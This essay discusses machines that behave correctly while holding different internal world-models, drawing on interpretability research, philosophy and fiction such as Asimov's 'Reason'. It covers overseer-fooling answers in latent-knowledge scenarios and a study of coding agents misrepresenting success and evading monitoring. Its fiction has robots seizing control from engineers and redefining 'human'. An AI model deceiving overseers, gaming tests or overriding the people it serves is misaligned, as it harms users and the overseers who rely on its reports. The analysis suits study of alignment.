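# Correct Behaviour with a Different Internal World-Model in Machines

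## What it means to behave correctly with a different picture of the world

A machine can do what its designers want in every case anyone has checked, yet have a different internal picture of the world from the one they had in mind. Researchers in AI safety and in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) want to know when this can happen, when it matters and how to detect it. The question also applies to people, and navigation by the stars is the clearest example.

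Suppose a ship's navigator believes that the stars turn around a motionless Earth. The navigator measures a star's height above the horizon with a sextant, looks up the star's position at that moment, and calculates how high it would appear from an assumed location. The difference between the two heights gives a line on the chart, and the ship is somewhere on that line. A second star gives a second line, and the ship is where they cross. *Sight Reduction*, a chapter of the US government's navigation manual, divides the work on each star into six steps, none of which depends on whether the Earth or the stars are moving. The tables don't depend on it either. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Nautical Almanac* lists the hourly positions of the Sun, Moon and planets relative to the Earth, to a tenth of an arcminute.

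The manual even teaches the false picture as a convenience. Another of its chapters, *Navigational Astronomy*, has readers imagine the stars on the inside of a vast sphere centred on the Earth, on the grounds that navigators care only about relative positions. Astronomy Notes' *Celestial Sphere Defined*, a page for students, uses the same sphere but warns them not to confuse it with reality. A navigator who missed the warning and took the sphere to be real would fix the ship's position just as well.

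The mistake of picturing a still Earth under a turning sky matters elsewhere, such as in correcting for ocean currents. *Navigational Astronomy* also notes that the Earth's rotation makes currents veer to the right north of the equator and to the left south of it. A navigator who has sailed only northern waters could learn the rightward drift as a rule of thumb and correct for it for years without trouble. On the first voyage south of the equator, the rule would give the wrong direction, and a navigator who pictured a still Earth would have had no reason to expect the change.

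The navigator in this example has the right goal, to reach the port the captain named, and behaves correctly by plotting accurate positions on the chart, but has a wrong world-model, in which the sky turns. A different navigator might have flawless astronomy and plan to wreck the ship for the insurance money, and the two charts could look the same until the last night. Behaviour of this sort is compliant, meaning that it meets the requirements in every case observed so far. The main difficulty is that it may not meet them in cases not yet observed.

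### What counts as a world-model

A world-model is whatever inside a system represents the state of its environment and how that state changes. In a neural network, we look for it in the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, worked with small networks that read handwritten digits. When one of these networks is given a picture of a seven, its last hidden layer produces 128 activations, which mean nothing to a human reader by themselves. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one fact from activations. Mutlu froze the networks and trained probes to name the digit from the 128 numbers alone. For each possible digit, the probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the digit with the highest total.

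Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, base a definition on this technique. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose world is a living room. A camera turns the room into an image, the first part of the network turns the image into activations, and the rest turns the activations into motor commands. The network contains a world-model if some simple function can compute from the activations the robot's position on a floor plan, as a person looking at the room would mark it. If α is the camera, f₁ the first part of the network, g the simple function and φ the mapping from the real room to the floor plan, the condition is that φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the room.

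The function g must be simple. If it could be any function, it might find the robot in the image by itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. Usually g has to be linear, which makes it a linear probe.

Even so, a probe can succeed for trivial reasons, and Li and colleagues add conditions to rule these out. They call a world-model "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe could compute it directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding a map of the world in a language model's activations does not by itself show that the map is learned in this sense. They call a world-model "emergent" if no simple function could compute it from the output either. A network whose task is to label the mood of a text will represent mood, for example, but that representation is not emergent.

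Another question is whether the network uses what the probe finds. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose value tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When they held the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. Li and colleagues call a world-model "causal" when it governs some aspect of the output in this way. They call a model "local" when it operates only in some situations, and they suspect that no one will find more than local models in general-purpose systems.

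The definition of a world-model does not depend on perfect behaviour. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no use in crediting it with a model of the game. They write their conditions as equations but expect only approximate equality, and they accept readings well above chance but far from perfect as fair evidence. Later studies of a network that plays the board game Othello found that a network may rely partly on a world-model and partly on miscellaneous rules of thumb. Meeting the definition approximately is therefore evidence of a world-model that explains part of the behaviour.

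The definition has two limits. First, it covers the state of the world but leaves the effects of actions to future work. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a world-model must also predict how the environment changes when the agent intervenes in it. The navigator's trouble with currents shows why a correct snapshot may not be enough. Second, nobody can write down φ as a formula that takes a real living room to a floor plan, so in practice researchers rely on descriptions a person can give. A system with an excellent map drawn in unfamiliar concepts could fail the test because nobody had thought of the right φ.

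### Why the conditions can change the answer

Developers usually shape a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a smaller, chosen dataset. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tuned the model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it then followed them in French too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes this as a sign that the network had acquired some representation of obedience that held across languages. The English examples alone did not establish this, because they were equally compatible with a rule that applied only to English.

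French was a mild case of distribution shift, where a system meets conditions that differ from those it was trained or tested in. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a case where the system's past behaviour doesn't show what it will do after the shift. A medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The paper describes two causal models that the AI might have. Both predict the same results for ordinary patients: B works for three in five and A for two in five, with the same breakdown by blood pressure. Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that fixes blood pressure at the better value. The equations of the first model then give a success rate of four in five for B and one in five for A, while those of the second give two in five for B and four in five for A. An AI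 with the first model would prescribe B and an AI with the second would prescribe A, but a hospital could not work out which model its AI had from records of ordinary patients, however many it collected.

A "belief" in this literature is only a probabilistic statement that follows from the system's internal model. It carries no claim about conscious conviction.

### Four ways for the picture to differ

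The simplest difference is a false belief. The navigator who believes that the stars turn around the Earth has one, as does the robot in Isaac Asimov's 1941 story "Reason", which keeps a space station's energy beam on target while denying that the Earth exists. A false belief implies a wrong prediction in some situation, even if nobody has encountered that situation yet.

A system can also hold true beliefs that use different concepts from its designers'. The things and properties a world-model uses to describe the world are its ontology, and a difference between the machine's concepts and its designers' is an ontology mismatch. The cognitive scientist Hutchins gives a human example in *Sailing the open ocean without instruments*, which describes Micronesian navigators who cross hundreds of miles of open sea and reliably reach tiny islands. Out of sight of land, they imagine that the canoe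 stands still while the islands ahead move toward it and those on either side slide past. Hutchins argues that this simplifies the problem by reducing the work of relating canoe, islands and stars. European and American researchers had kept trying to interpret the system using their own tradition's assumptions. Hutchins never sailed with these navigators and admits to being unsure of the account, but the example still shows how an observer could misjudge such a system. Anyone who searched the method for the canoe's changing position would find a canoe that never moves, and might dismiss a sound method as a delusion.

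A machine may also behave correctly with no unified picture of the world, only rules that work locally. A navigator could reach every familiar port from a notebook of copied courses. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines a small network that draws a skull by taking the coordinates of each pixel and returning its colour. The drawing is right at every point, but a network that has learned the image by the usual training method tends to produce the skull's two matching sides through separate, tangled pathways, so nothing inside it corresponds to the skull's symmetry. The paper argues that large language models could resemble the skull network, but leaves open whether they do.

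Finally, a system may have an accurate picture of the world but not report it. Researchers call this unreported information latent knowledge, and they call the problem of getting it out "eliciting latent knowledge". A navigator might similarly work out that the ship is off course but log the expected position, because the captain has always praised a tidy log. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes how training could produce this behaviour in a machine. Human supervisors sometimes reward an answer because of their own false beliefs. If they do so regularly, training favours answers that convince them over answers that are true, and a model with a better picture of the world has more opportunity to exploit the difference.

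### A wrong picture and a wrong goal

These gaps all differ from having the wrong goal, although the behaviour can look alike. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the standard example. An agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reserves the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases like this, in which the system can do what its designers intended but its behaviour fits some other goal. If the system can't do what they intended, the failure is one of capability.

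Some systems are built to keep their model of the world separate from their model of what is rewarded. PlaNet, a 2018 agent that plans ahead, has one learned model of how states follow one another and another of how much reward a state brings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that improving the first kind of model will probably reduce an agent's blunders. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

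Giving a system accurate information is a fair test for false beliefs, because it corrects them but leaves a wrong goal unchanged. A system that follows purely local rules tends to behave incoherently outside the range they cover, whereas an agent with a wrong goal still acts competently. Foreign concepts are harder to separate from wrong goals, because goals are made of concepts. If a system's concept of "honest" differs even slightly from the human one, a strong search for profitable plans may find exactly those that are honest by its standard and dishonest by ours, and the mismatch of concepts has then become a wrong goal. It is also hard to classify a system that has an accurate picture of the world but doesn't report it. The fault may lie in a goal, such as sounding convincing, or merely in a habit of giving the kind of answer that people give.

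In real systems, it is often hard to distinguish a wrong goal from a failure of capability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal often causes a failure of capability, and that nobody could show conclusively that the published examples involved a learned goal.

### Where the views part

There are four main views on how much these gaps matter. The first is that correct behaviour is enough, and the second is that the gap is a central danger. The third is that capable systems will come to share one picture of the world, and the fourth is that networks contain partial rules and no single picture. Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact.

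Good behaviour does not mathematically determine a system's inner model, as the two medical models already prove. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a network of four units with feedback loops and a simple one-way chain respond to inputs with identical probabilities. The two differ in φ, a measure of how far the parts of a system work as an integrated whole, which is 0.28 bits for the looped network and zero for the chain. Every looped network has such a twin over any chosen span of time. Those who defend judging systems by their behaviour can reasonably reply that users have no reason to care about the difference between the twins, because no input within that span exposes it, whereas a second drug would expose the difference between the medical models. It remains unclear how much room is left for a consequential difference in the inner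 model once a system has behaved well under a very wide range of conditions.

It is unclear whether trained systems share our picture of the world. The "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) takes as a starting point, proposes that networks with different data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. One argument for it is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. Mutlu offers some evidence against it. Pairs of digit-reading networks started out identical, learned two sets of digits in opposite orders, and then went through the same final training. In 16 of 20 pairs the accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, yet the internal representations still differed by 0.139 on a scale where zero means perfect agreement. In a further five pairs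 the difference had not faded after 50,000 updates of common training. I would be cautious about generalising from handwritten digits. Also, with enough labelled examples, linear probes recovered the digit almost equally well from both members of a pair, so the networks differed much more in how they arranged the information than in what information they held. Even if two networks did agree, their shared picture would not necessarily be a human one.

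A network's inner picture can be hard to read, even with access to its interior. For the looped network and its twin, *The price of knowing how a network computes* finds that recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four does so in about four. This is encouraging, but the experimenter knows both candidates in advance and only has to choose between them. When several units go unrecorded, a third of φ can remain undetermined however long the recordings are. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses networks simple enough for exact mathematics and shows that solutions with the same inputs, outputs and error can use different internal representations, which changes what a linear probe can decode. If a probe fails to decode some information, that information may be missing or in a form the probe cannot read.

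## Robots in fiction that do the right thing under false beliefs

*Reason* (Asimov, 1941) is about a robot that does a dangerous job perfectly while rejecting nearly everything its makers tell it about the job. The story takes place on Solar Station 5, which collects energy from the Sun and beams it to the planets. Heat, radiation and electron storms make the station miserable to work on, and robots have taken over almost every task there. Two human executives remain, the engineers Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan. They have just assembled the robot, QT-1, which will replace them if it proves itself.

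QT-1 does not accept that Powell and Donovan made it. It is sure only that it exists because it thinks, and it takes as self-evident that no being can create another superior to itself. The two men are soft, depend on food for energy and fall into what QT-1 considers a coma every night, so it reasons that they can't be its makers. Its creator must be more powerful, and the only candidate on the station is the energy converter, which everyone there serves. QT-1 calls the converter the Master and concludes that it made humans first, replaced them with simple robots, and finally made QT-1. It dismisses Earth, the other planets and the stars as a fantasy.

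The engineers, Powell and Donovan, try to prove QT-1 wrong. Powell points out that some of the specks outside the window look like disks through a telescope, and QT-1 replies that the telescope magnifies the dots that receive beams, to help with aiming. The engineers then build a simple robot while QT-1 watches, and QT-1 says they only assembled parts that the Master had created. It has read every book in the station's library and thinks the Master supplied them because humans can't reason and need some explanation of their existence. Accurate information doesn't correct QT-1's false belief, because the robot can explain away every new fact from its own assumptions. Powell complains that logic can prove anything from the right postulates, and that he and QT-1 have different ones.

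QT-1 soon converts the station's other robots, and they kneel before the machinery and ignore Donovan's orders. When Donovan spits on one of the power tubes, QT-1 bars both engineers from the control room and the engine room and puts guards on their door. Powell has just worked out that an electron storm is about to cross the beam to Earth, but the engineers can only watch through a window. A deviation of a hundredth of a millisecond of arc (a millisecond of arc is about a 3.6-millionth of a degree) would throw the beam out of focus and burn hundreds of square miles.

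After the storm, QT-1 brings Powell the day's readings, apparently as a kindness. They show that the robot kept the beam on the receiving station to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond of arc, a hundredth of the deviation that would be dangerous. QT-1 doesn't know what "focus" means and has never heard of a receiving station. It says it merely kept the dials at equilibrium, as the Master wished.

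### Why the error never reached the beam

An operator can hold the beam on target without believing that the target exists. If the station's dial correctly shows the angle between the beam and the receiving station, anyone who keeps the reading at zero keeps the beam on target, whether they think the dial measures the distance from a city or the displeasure of a god. Powell recognises this when he says that he and Donovan only ever followed dials, instruments and graphs.

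QT-1's picture of the world is also partly right. Before it has worked out any theology, it correctly tells Powell that the station sends beams to some of the dots outside, always the same ones, and that the beams shift as the dots shift. A probe trained on QT-1's brain to find the direction of Earth would probably succeed, because QT-1 has to keep track of that dot. But QT-1 does not know that the dot is a planet with five billion people on it.

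That knowledge would matter if the dial went wrong. If a worn part added a constant b to the reading, so that d = e + b, an operator who held d at zero would hold the beam off target by b, and the paper record would show no error. If b reached a hundredth of a millisecond of arc, part of the Earth would burn. Engineers who believe Earth exists have a reason to check the dial by other means, such as a telescope or a call to the receiving station. QT-1 has no such reason, and it has already dismissed what telescopes show as an optical illusion. Powell learns of QT-1's success from the station's own instruments. The only outside check comes when his relief, Franz Muller, arrives and, asked how Earth is, tells him it is "still spinning."

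The station also has to work with its neighbours. Early in the story, Donovan sees through the telescope that the beam from Station 4 has reached Mars, and tells Powell they can now break their own beam to that planet. The handover is on schedule, so following a timetable would have led to the same action. If Station 4 were late one day, an operator who believed in Mars would keep the beam on, but one who followed only the timetable would cut the planet's power.

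### The engineers' verdict

Donovan asks how they can trust the station to a robot that doesn't believe in Earth. Powell asks whether it can handle the station, and Donovan admits that it can. Powell replies, "Then what's the difference what he believes!"

Powell has decent grounds for this. QT-1 is a few weeks old at most and has never experienced an electron storm, yet it handles this one better than Powell has seen any handled before. People also rely on things they don't understand. *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, UNC Charlotte's teaching notes on the story, points out that we use mobile phones without needing to know anything about satellites or towers. But someone who knows nothing about phone towers will still take a broken phone to a repair shop, while QT-1 has locked the repairmen in their quarters.

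Powell also judges QT-1 only by its handling of the beam. QT-1's beliefs did not affect how it read the dials, but they led it to disobey orders, take over the workforce and imprison two men.

Powell then suggests that new QT robots could each spend up to a week on the station learning the new religion from QT-1, then go to run other stations. They would keep the dials steady but have no reason to suspect that a dial was wrong. If the stations' instruments shared a fault, the robots would miss it at every station. Powell tells Muller only that the robot is pretty good.

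### One robot, two explanations

The story exists in two versions, and they explain QT-1's good behaviour differently. The 1941 text never mentions Asimov's Laws of Robotics. In it, the designers have ruled out any brain pattern that might lead to anger or hate, and Donovan protests that the robots are guaranteed to be subordinate. Powell replies that they are, but only to the Master. *Runaround*, an exhibition page from Vanderbilt University Libraries, identifies a story published in 1942 as the first to state the Three Laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

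Asimov added the Laws to "Reason" for the 1950 collection *I, Robot*. Powell still talks about the dials, but he now also explains QT-1's behaviour by the First Law, which outranks the Second. A stable beam keeps people on Earth from harm, and QT-1 believes it can keep the beam more stable than the engineers can, so it must keep them out of the control room. Powell says this holds whether or not the robot knows what it is doing.

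QT-1 does the same things during the storm in both versions, so nobody watching could tell which robot was on the station. The two would behave differently only if keeping the dials at zero no longer kept humans safe. If a dial's calibration drifted, the 1941 robot would still keep it at zero and burn the Earth, while the 1950 robot, if Powell is right, would somehow avoid doing so.

Powell's new explanation is not very reassuring for AI safety, because safety now depends entirely on laws the robot is unaware of. QT-1 thinks that humans have outlived their purpose, and none of the reasons it gives for its actions would protect anybody on Earth if the Laws failed. Asking QT-1 about its motives wouldn't reveal whether the Laws were working, because it would talk only about the Master.

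The explanation is also hard to make coherent. For the First Law to make QT-1 hold the beam steady, something inside the robot must represent that people live where the beam lands. In that case, QT-1 has an accurate picture of the world that its reasoning and speech cannot access. This would make it a case of latent knowledge as well as false belief.

The ending supports the same conclusion. QT-1 lets Powell and Donovan board the relief ship even though it thinks they are going to their "dissolution". If the law against letting humans come to harm through inaction depended on what QT-1 believes, QT-1 should have stopped them. The law must therefore depend on the facts, by some route that Asimov doesn't describe. The robots that side with QT-1 raise a similar problem. They are simple machines that clean tubes, yet they would have to foresee that disobeying Donovan was the best way to protect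 people on Earth.

Powell's confidence in the Laws is a little like QT-1's confidence in the Master. In an opening scene of the revised story, which McKinnon reads aloud for a podcast in *Asimov and Reason*, Powell calms his nerves with the thought that the Laws have to hold. UNC Charlotte casts QT-1 as a rationalist, who reasons from assumptions it never questions, and the engineers as empiricists, who go by observation. But it adds in a footnote that the engineers could also be considered rationalists throughout *I, Robot*, because they treat the Laws as given. Powell's proof that the takeover was inevitable fits this reading, since it starts from an assumption he never tests.

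### Robots that redefine "human"

The Laws require robots to protect human beings but do not define "human being". In "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him", a 1974 story in the same series, this omission causes a commercial problem for the manufacturer, U.S. Robots. The company wants to sell robots on Earth, but the Second Law would make them obey any fool or criminal. Its director of research therefore designs the George series, which will start by obeying everyone and gradually learn whose orders deserve obedience.

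Two of these robots, George Nine and George Ten, sensibly advise the company to start with robot birds and insects, which would correct ecological problems, get the public used to robots, and be too limited to need the Laws. The company then puts the two Georges in storage, where they keep talking in the brief moments when their power rises high enough. They agree that a robot should prefer the orders of an educated, principled and rational person, and that superficial physical differences such as skin colour or disability are irrelevant. They judge themselves the best qualified people they know of by these standards, and conclude that they are a superior form of human being whose orders should take priority over those of ordinary humans.

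The Georges have changed their concept of a human being, but they have no false belief about anatomy or about who built them. This is an ontology mismatch, so giving them more facts would not correct it. It seems the company would have approved of each step, since it wanted robots that could tell good judgement from bad, and any decent designer would want them to ignore skin colour. The problem arises when the robots apply both principles to a case the designers hadn't considered. Because the robots are in storage, their new concept has not yet led to any disobedience, and the company could not have discovered it from their advice about birds.

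In the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, some robots have too narrow a concept of a human. The people of the planet Solaria have vanished, leaving millions of robots behind, and something is destroying the ships of visitors from other worlds. The Solarians had taught their robots to count only people with a Solarian accent as human, so a robot can kill a visitor without breaking the First Law as it understands it. The heroine, Gladia, was born on Solaria and can pass the accent test, but her companions from other worlds can't.

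On a planet where everyone is Solarian, the robots can use accent to identify exactly the same people as the ordinary concept of a human being would include. Residents could test the robots for centuries and find them safe. The first foreign visitor is a distribution shift, and the robots' response is lethal. Their definition of a human differs from everyone else's, but the Solarians chose it deliberately, so the robots would have passed a test of whether they matched their designers' intentions.

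Two other robots in the same novel, Daneel and Giskard, infer a further law that puts protecting humanity as a whole above protecting individuals. Following this law, Giskard lets a man carry out a plan to make the Earth slowly radioactive, because he expects the people forced to leave to settle the galaxy with new energy. The strain of breaking the First Law for an uncertain benefit destroys him, but his prediction proves correct. Giskard is very different from QT-1 because he correctly predicts the consequences and still endangers the Earth.

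### Klara and the Sun

The narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is Klara, a solar-powered robot companion for a child, known as an Artificial Friend. From a shop window she sees a beggar and his dog lie motionless for a whole day, and she takes them to be dead. The next morning they are alive, and she concludes that the Sun has revived them with a special kind of nourishment. Klara does get her energy from the Sun, and she misreads this one event as evidence that the Sun nourishes people and dogs too.

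While Klara stays in the shop, this belief does no harm. Then a family buys her for Josie, a girl who is gravely ill. Klara walks to a barn where she thinks the Sun rests at night and asks him to save Josie, promising to destroy a machine that had filled the street outside the shop with smoke. She keeps the promise with the help of Josie's father, giving up some of the fluid in her head to do it, though she knows this may reduce her abilities. Josie gets worse. Klara pleads with the Sun again, and some days later sunlight floods the sickroom and Josie begins to recover, which to Klara is further evidence for her belief. She ends the novel in a scrapyard, still grateful to the Sun.

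Klara is devoted to Josie, as her buyers would want, and she wrecks a machine and damages herself only because she is mistaken about what makes people well. QT-1 is mistaken about far more, yet it keeps its beam on target because it can choose the right control settings without any belief about Earth. Klara, by contrast, uses her false belief to choose what to do. If QT-1 had believed that kneeling steadied the dials, it would have let the beam go off target during the storm.

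A robot with a different concept of a human being uses that concept every time it applies the First Law, but its behaviour looks normal until it meets someone who counts as human under one definition and not under the other. On Solaria this happens when a foreign ship lands. For the Georges it would happen if one of them and an ordinary human gave conflicting orders, which is impossible while they are in storage.

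### What a story can and cannot show

A story can show that a situation is possible in principle, and "Reason" is a good counterexample to the claim that a machine must understand what its work is for in order to do it well. The 1941 version is stronger because it needs only dials that track the beam, and a reader can check that reasoning without trusting Asimov about robots. The 1950 version shows that a plausible story can hide a gap in its explanation, since it reads just as smoothly but depends on a law that responds to facts the robot denies.

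Fiction gives almost no evidence about how likely a machine is to behave correctly under false beliefs. Asimov could have let the storm swing the beam onto a city without changing QT-1's theology. Counting how often fictional robots go wrong wouldn't help either, since writers choose their cases for the plot. McKinnon describes the stories about the Three Laws as mostly puzzles about how the Laws might fail. Vanderbilt University Libraries credit "Runaround" with portraying robots as helpful companions rather than threats, but that was also the author's choice.

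The numbers in a story are also unreliable. Over the distance from the Sun to the Earth, an error of a hundredth of a millisecond of arc would move the end of the beam by about seven metres, which is a strangely small shift to burn hundreds of square miles. The figure makes the scene tense, but it is not a sound basis for estimating how much error a real system could tolerate.

Fictional robots also acquire their beliefs in ways that suit the story. QT-1 forms its religion after two days of introspection, with a brain whose pathways engineers calculated in advance. Modern neural networks form their internal representations through training on large amounts of data, and nothing in the story suggests that such training would produce a belief like QT-1's in the Master. McKinnon doubts that today's AIs will start worshipping an imaginary creator on no evidence, and adds ironically that humans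 would never do so either.

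## The view that correct behaviour is enough

Powell, the engineer in "Reason", decides that a robot's beliefs make no difference as long as it holds the beam on target. Philosophers have defended more careful versions of this position since 1950. Some hold that having a belief means being disposed to behave in certain ways, so a state with no possible effect on behaviour would not be a belief. Others make only the practical claim that behaviour is what we can test and what does harm, which a developer can accept without any theory of belief.

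### Turing and Dennett

Alan Turing opened his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" with the question of whether machines can think, then dismissed it as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

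Turing recognised that a machine might think very differently from us. He worried that such a machine would unfairly lose the imitation game, but thought this would no longer be a concern once a machine won. He didn't ask whether a winning machine might also think differently. He pointed out that we can't observe other people's thinking either, and politely assume that they think.

Turing replaces a question about the inside of a machine with a test of what it does. This method is useful to developers even though most of them do not need a machine that can pass for a person. QT-1 could run the station even if its conversation revealed it to be a machine within a minute.

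In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physics, from its design, or from what would be rational given certain beliefs and desires. He called the third way the intentional stance. Someone who takes it towards a chess program works out what the program ought to know (the rules and the position), assumes that it wants to win, and predicts that it will choose a good move. This works without any knowledge of the code. In Dennett's view, a thing has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour this way reliably and in detail. A lectern doesn't have beliefs on this account, because saying that it wants to stay where it is would predict nothing we couldn't predict already.

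Suppose someone claims that an autopilot secretly believes the Earth stands still, although in every possible situation it would act as if it believed the Earth turns. On Dennett's account, it has no such secret belief, because both descriptions of its beliefs predict the same behaviour and there is no further fact that could make one right and the other wrong.

On Dennett's account, a machine's beliefs depend on what it would do in every possible situation, including those that nobody has tried. The two medical AIs described earlier would have behaved differently, though only when every patient took a second drug, so Dennett can say that they had different beliefs all along. His account therefore gives no reason to trust a machine after a finite number of tests.

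Dennett argued that the room for hidden differences shrinks as a system becomes more complex. A simple thermostat might track the temperature of a room, but the same device could be wired to regulate something else. If engineers give it more sensors and more ways to act, it will work in fewer possible environments. Dennett thought that a rich enough system would have only one interpretation left in practice, though others would always remain possible in principle. How far this holds for trained networks is partly a mathematical question, and there are formal limits on what behaviour can reveal.

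If beliefs are dispositions to behave, then giving a model a new belief should change what it does on tasks unrelated to the training. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that this sometimes happens. Models trained to believe that they were worthless were 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe the opposite. But some predictions failed. All the models refused harmful requests at least 94% of the time, so an evaluator who checked only refusals would hardly have noticed the new beliefs.

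### The practical argument

Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, relying on what it did for patients. Around 1980, researchers compared children who had taken aspirin during viral infections with children who hadn't, and linked the drug to a rare and dangerous illness. Observing outcomes showed both that aspirin was useful and that it could be dangerous for these children.

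Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, applied a similar approach to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software over many steps. Of 8,600 real sessions, about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. The missing test was enough to prove the claim false, whatever the agent's internal world-model.

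Researchers who study the inside of networks also rely on behaviour as evidence. The best evidence that the neuron Radford and colleagues found represented sentiment was that changing its value changed the reviews the network wrote. A defender of behavioural testing can reasonably ask what use a claim about a network's internal world-model would be if it didn't help predict what the network does.

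### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" describes a machine that passes any test of conversation without being intelligent. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers who write down every such conversation in which one party's replies make sense, and store them all in the machine. When the interrogator types an opening message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that message and types the next line. After the interrogator's second message, it finds one that begins with all three messages so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

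Block's machine could chat about the streets of Paris although nothing in it represents the city's layout. Block concluded that all the intelligence it showed was its programmers', and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. Li and colleagues conclude the same about their tic-tac-toe table.

The usual reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose the interrogator has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, and the conversation lasts 30 turns. The table then needs entries for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this but thought it irrelevant, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. One imaginable machine that has this capacity but lacks intelligence is enough to refute that definition.

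I think Block is right, but his argument does little to weaken behaviour as evidence about real machines. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has argued that, because physical storage is limited, a machine that keeps up a long and varied enough conversation can't just be looking up its answers in a table. A table would also fail to generalise. One compiled for an hour's conversation has no answers for the sixty-first minute, or for questions about events after the programmers finished it. A system that can answer questions its makers never listed must produce its answers in some more compact way.

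However, that compact method doesn't have to use our concepts or be right outside the range of the test. Both medical AIs, for example, were compact. Although a table of all conversations is impossible, a table of answers to a 500-question exam would fit on any phone. A model trained on the questions could do well by recalling the answers, so Block's machine is a practical concern for narrow tests, even if it is only a thought experiment for broad ones.

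### Inferring a model's beliefs from its choices

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether treating a language model as a believer helps to predict what it does. They used nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and gave them 500 cases in each of three settings. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

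Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions about each case. The model had to give a probability in one, choose from five ranges or degrees of likelihood in two, and make a decision in the other thirteen. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. One version was an instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least one in three. Another was a bet that gained two points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise, and a third described missing a sick patient as twice as bad as screening a healthy one. A bet that gains r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1), so an agent that maximised its expected score would switch from no to yes at one in three in all three versions.

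Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constants αⱼ and βⱼ describe how the model responds to that particular question. The requirement that βⱼ be positive means that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Some restriction like this is essential, since a single real number could otherwise encode any pattern of answers and a good fit would mean nothing.

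Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the model's statements about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the statements. For the strongest models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The strongest models also stayed predictable on a subject and a way of asking the question that had not been used to estimate the constants.

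Asking a strong model for a probability was a good way to measure its belief. For the best models, that answer alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent. When the prompt presented the choice as a bet, they often acted only at a higher probability, while the strongest models largely did not show this effect. Smolin and Wilder still think it useful to describe the weaker models as having degrees of belief, but not ones that the models hold as probabilities and apply consistently.

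It is less clear whether the beliefs belong to the model, meaning its fixed weights, or to an instance, meaning the model together with the text it is working from. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason five separate times about each of 30 cases in every setting, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, so instances of a model have a good deal in common. But a developer can only partly predict what one instance will believe about a patient from what another believes.

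These results support Dennett's approach, at least for short problems with two possible answers. But they measure coherence, and a coherent belief can be false. QT-1 would do very well on such a test, because its statements about the Master predict its actions perfectly. A model that kept up a pretence through all 16 questions would also look coherent, and on Dennett's account the pretence would count as its belief unless it behaved differently elsewhere.

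### When a model thinks it is in a test

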